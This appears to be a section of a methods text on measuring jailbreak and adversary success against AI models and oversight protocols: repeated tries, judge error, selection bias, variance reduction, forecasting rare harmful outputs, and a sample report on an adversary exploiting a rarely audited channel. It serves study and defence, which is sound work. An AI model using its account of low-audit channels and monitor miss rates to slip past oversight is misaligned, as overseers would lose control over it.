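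Comparisons between attacks can be meaningless if the attacks get different numbers of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported success rates of 89 percent for a new jailbreak method and 31 percent for an older one, but gave the new method 392 tries per request and the older one a single try. An attack that works 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The paper also reports that sending Llama 2 7B Chat unaltered harmful requests 50 times each, with highly random sampling, succeeded on 83 percent of requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in another study had reached 88 percent on that model with about 50 tries, though with a different judge. A tester should therefore check that a sophisticated attack beats simple repetition.

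Which of two attacks is more effective can also depend on the number of tries. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first try but better by the fifteenth.

Scoring errors also add up over repeated tries. If a scorer wrongly counts one failed attack in 1,000 as a success, then after 1,000 tries it will report at least one success on 63 percent of targets that have no weakness. Even with a single try, a comparison between two systems can still be unfair when the scorer is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on both. The measured success rates are 60 and 46 percent, because the judge makes different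 kinds of mistake on each system.

### Choosing the best attack

Suppose a tester tries 20 attacks 100 times each, and each has a true success rate of 10 percent. By luck, the best will appear to succeed about 16 percent of the time. Reporting 16 percent would overstate the loss, so it would not be a valid lower bound on the worst case. The tester has to run the chosen attack again on fresh trials, where its success rate will average 10 percent. The same applies to choosing the best saved copy of an attacker during training.

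Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated this error with identical candidates and 500 test items. The best of three candidates looked 1.5 percentage points better than it was, and the best of 50 looked 4.0 points better. A system with 50 candidates beat an equally good one with three in 94 percent of comparisons. Scoring on items that played no part in the choice kept the average error within 0.4 points. Similarly, if one monitor faces 50 candidate attacks and another faces three, the first may look weaker just because its testers searched harder.

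A tester can get fresh trials from the same pool by dividing it first. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) splits a benchmark's tasks at random, ranks models on one half and scores them on the other. For AI oversight, the two halves should contain different tasks, because an attack may be adapted to the tasks used to choose it. As a similar precaution, Rudolph and colleagues reran their best training settings with new seeds.

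### Variance reduction

Testers can reduce the effect of luck when comparing two monitors by running both on the same attacks, so that an unusually hard set affects both. Suppose the old monitor misses 40 of 400 attacks and the new one misses 28, a difference of 3 percentage points. If the monitors faced separate sets of attacks, the standard error would be 2.0 points, so the difference could easily be luck. But if they faced the same attacks, and both monitors missed 20 of them, the standard error falls to 1.3 points and the improvement is statistically significant.

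AIVAT, the action-informed value assessment tool, removes luck from the results of single games. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) developed it in *AIVAT* for poker, where even long matches can be inconclusive. In one 80,000-hand match, professionals beat the program Claudico by a margin they considered huge, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

The method corrects for every random choice whose probabilities the tester knows. It needs a rough estimate of how good each possible result is. The correction is the probability-weighted average of these estimates minus the estimate for the result that occurred, so it lowers the score after a lucky draw and raises it after an unlucky one. These corrections average to zero even when the estimates are wrong, so they add no bias.

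In the three-channel example, suppose the adversary attacks B, which the overseer audits 10 percent of the time. The loss is 6 without an audit and 0 with one, so it averages 5.4, with a standard deviation of 1.8. If the tester wrongly estimates the damage as 5, the average loss estimated before the draw is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

| Result of the draw | Probability | Raw loss | Correction | Corrected loss |
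|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit of B | 0.9 | 6 | 4.5 − 5 = −0.5 | 5.5 |
| Audit of B | 0.1 | 0 | 4.5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |

The corrected loss still averages 5.4, but its standard deviation is only 0.3, so the tester needs one thirty-sixth as many trials for the same precision. If the tester had used the correct estimate, 6, every trial would give exactly 5.4.

AIVAT also averages over the private cards a player could have held, given that player's known strategy. In no-limit hold'em, this cut the standard deviation by about 68 percent, enough to reach the same conclusions with a tenth of the hands. An overseer usually knows the protocol's audit probabilities, so at least the variance from random audits is easy to remove.

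The tester must finalize the estimates before seeing the results, because estimates fitted to the results can support false conclusions. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) fitted estimates to 10,000 hands played by the poker program Pluribus and human professionals. They could then "prove" with overwhelming statistical significance both that a player had won and that the same player had lost.

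Another method, importance sampling, makes rare events more common and then corrects for the change. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a success. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Testers need the probability of each answer under both models, which they may not have for a commercial model.

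### Errors in simulated payoff tables

Errors in PSRO's table of simulated losses can make it choose a worse mixture of protocols. If every entry is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, the chosen mixture's worst loss against the attacks in the table is at most $2\varepsilon$ above the lowest achievable. The bound is $2\varepsilon$ because the table can understate the chosen mixture's worst loss by up to $\varepsilon$ and overstate the best mixture's by up to $\varepsilon$.

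Suppose losses range from 0 to 10 and the table covers 20 protocols and 20 attacks. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating all 400 entries to within 0.5 with 95 percent confidence takes about 1,940 runs per entry, or 775,000 in total. It takes fewer runs to choose the mixture from a rougher table, then test only that mixture afresh against each of the 20 attacks. Those tests take about 27,000 runs for the same precision. They also correct for the solver's tendency to favour protocols that did well by chance in the first simulation.

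### Curves of success against effort

A single success rate doesn't show whether the attacker was still improving when the test stopped. The tester should plot success against effort, with a separate curve for each attacker and kind of effort. Effort could mean training compute for a trained attacker, as in the measure of robustness used for Go. For an attacker that just keeps trying, it means the number of attempts per target.

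Feng and colleagues extend the second kind of curve beyond the data. They assume that targets' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If $S(n)$ is the share of targets that fall within $n$ tries, their preferred estimate for a larger number $N$ is

$$1-S(N)\approx\big(1-S(n)\big)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The number $\alpha$, estimated from the results so far, measures how quickly the share of surviving targets shrinks as tries increase. If 60 percent of targets survive 100 tries and $\alpha$ is 0.3, about 30 percent should survive 1,000. In the paper's experiments, forecasts for 1,000 tries based on the first 100 had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

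The forecast depends on the assumed distribution. If 90 percent of targets survive ten tries, the share surviving 1,000 could be anywhere from 90 percent, if the survivors have no weakness, to 0.003 percent, if all targets are equally weak. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that even the full record of successes per target generally doesn't determine what happens beyond the number of tries observed. Testing more targets makes the record more precise but doesn't remove this uncertainty.

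Singh and Singh use public data on language models solving mathematics problems, where an unsolved problem corresponds to a target that resists attack. For one model, a record of 16 tries per problem was compatible with anywhere from 0.003 to 7.6 percent of problems remaining unsolved after 1,000 tries. With 64 tries, the range narrowed to between 3.1 and 3.2 percent. On an easier set of problems, a beta model fitted to 64 tries predicted that 0.001 percent would remain unsolved, while the best estimate was 0.2 percent. They don't reject such models, but they ask researchers to report forecasts separately from direct measurements.

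A plateau in the curve shows that more of the same effort has stopped helping this attacker for now, but the attacker may not have reached the worst case. Suppose a search finds a new kind of attack once every 1,000 hours on average, with the same chance in every hour. It has a 74 percent chance of finding nothing in any given 300 hours. The cyclic adversary in Go broke out of a plateau like this. A plateau is better evidence of the worst case if several different attackers reach it and those attackers have found planted weaknesses with less effort.

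### Extrapolating to rare failures

A company may run its protocol on far more inputs than it can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small sample of inputs to forecast how dangerous the worst input in a much larger deployment will be. For each input in the sample, they estimate the probability $p$, however small, that the model produces the harmful behaviour. They convert this to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one is, and extend the line to the scale of the deployment.

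Suppose the worst input in 100 causes harm with probability $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 with probability $10^{-4}$. The exponent's magnitude has fallen by a third. If it falls by a third with every further tenfold increase in the number of inputs, the worst input in 10,000 causes harm about 0.2 percent of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7 percent.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. They assumed that requests in the sample and in deployment came from the same distribution and that adversaries did not adapt.

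The method did worse in a later test by Schwarzer and Niekum (*Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, 2026). They used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a response began with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. They show that this can happen when deployment includes a dangerous kind of input too rare to appear in the sample. If one prompt in 100 million is of that kind, a sample of a million will probably miss it, but a deployment of ten billion will contain about 100.

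Predicting severe failures from mild ones has similar problems. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) used mild errors on easier questions to predict how many severe errors 21 language models would make on harder ones. The predictions ranked the models somewhat better than chance, but they were too low for 17 of the models and never too high.

These forecasts are useful for ordinary failures, where the inputs don't depend on the protocol. An adaptive adversary looks for the rare inputs that the sample lacks, so a forecast from ordinary inputs can't replace a search for attacks.

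### Dividing the budget

Extra trials of the same attack become less valuable fairly quickly. For an attack that works 10 percent of the time, 100 trials give a standard error of 3 percentage points, and 400 trials give 1.5. If the tester could instead use those 300 extra trials to find an attack that works 20 percent of the time, the measured success rate would rise by 10 points, far more than the 1.5 points of error they would have removed. Testers should usually spend most of the budget on searching and keep enough for a final measurement. Showing that an attack succeeds less than 1 percent of the time takes about 300 trials without a success, so the tester can set those trials aside before the search begins.

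The effort curves can guide the choice between adding attackers and training one for longer. If one attacker has a 50 percent chance of finding a weakness, adding a second that is equally good and independent raises the chance that at least one finds it to 75 percent. Doubling the first attacker's training would be as useful only if it raised that attacker's chance to 75 percent. Two copies of the same attacker are rarely independent, so the second should differ in method or starting point. Longer training makes sense for an attacker whose curve is still rising.

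Jones and colleagues tested whether forecasts can help with such decisions. They had a fixed budget to spend on attack prompts from either a cheap model or one 10 to 100 times as expensive. Their method used small samples of each model's prompts and chose the better option 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two results differed by a factor of more than 100, it was right 79 percent of the time. Forecasts are a reasonable guide when the difference between the options is large, but the tester should update them as results come in.

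### Fixed and adaptive tests together

A fixed set of attacks is still the best way to check whether a change to the protocol has reopened an old weakness. The tester can run it on every version with the same tasks, scoring and number of tries, which makes small differences easier to detect. To claim that the current version is robust, the tester needs to run a new adaptive search against it.

Testers can add attacks found by the adaptive search to the fixed set, but they should keep reporting results for the old and new parts separately. Suppose version 1 of a monitor misses 10 of 200 attacks, or 5 percent. A search then finds 50 new attacks that beat it. Version 2 misses the same 10 old attacks and 25 of the new ones, which is 14 percent of the enlarged set. Version 2 is better, since version 1 would miss 24 percent of the enlarged set, but it looks worse if its 14 percent is compared with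 version 1's original 5 percent.

Even that comparison may favor version 2. The 50 attacks were added to the set because they had succeeded against version 1, and some may have succeeded by luck. Rerunning them against both versions removes this advantage. Some of the fixed set should also stay hidden from the developers.

### A model report

The report below applies these rules to the three-channel protocol that audits A, B and C with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Its counts are invented but realistic. A tester who knows the audit rates and damage could calculate the exact losses, which are 2 for the script and 5.4 for the worst case. The report uses counts because a tester of a real protocol would usually have to estimate the chance of catching an attack.

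| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Protocol | One audit per batch, with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, unchanged throughout the test |
| Loss | Average damage per batch, with one attack per batch. An unaudited attack does 10 units of damage in A, 6 in B and 4 in C. Audit costs and false alarms don't count |
| Access | The adversary knows the audit rates and the damage in each channel, and sees each audit result after the batch. It doesn't see the current draw. A catch doesn't end the game |
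| Search effort | One learning attacker, trained for 3,000 rehearsal batches, with no improvement after the first 200 |
| Attacks tried | Always A, always B, always C and the learned attack, for 100 batches each. Always B did the most damage |
| Loss against the script | Always A succeeded in 204 of 1,000 fresh batches, for a loss of 2.04 |
| Loss against the chosen attack | Always B succeeded in 897 of 1,000 fresh batches, for a loss of 5.38 |
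| Lower bound on worst-case loss | 5.28, with 95 percent confidence |
| Upper bound on worst-case loss | 10, because access controls prevent greater damage |
| Evaluation gap | Measured at 3.34, and at least 3.1 with 95 percent confidence |
| Checks on null results | The learning attacker found two of three planted weaknesses: a low audit rate for A and a draw that repeated the previous one. It missed a version that never audited A in every tenth batch |
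| Supported claim | With this access, an adversary can cause an average loss of at least 5.28 per batch. The scripted test understated the worst-case loss by at least 3.1 |
| Unsupported claim | No attack can do better than always attacking B. The search missed a planted timing weakness, so it could also have missed a real one |
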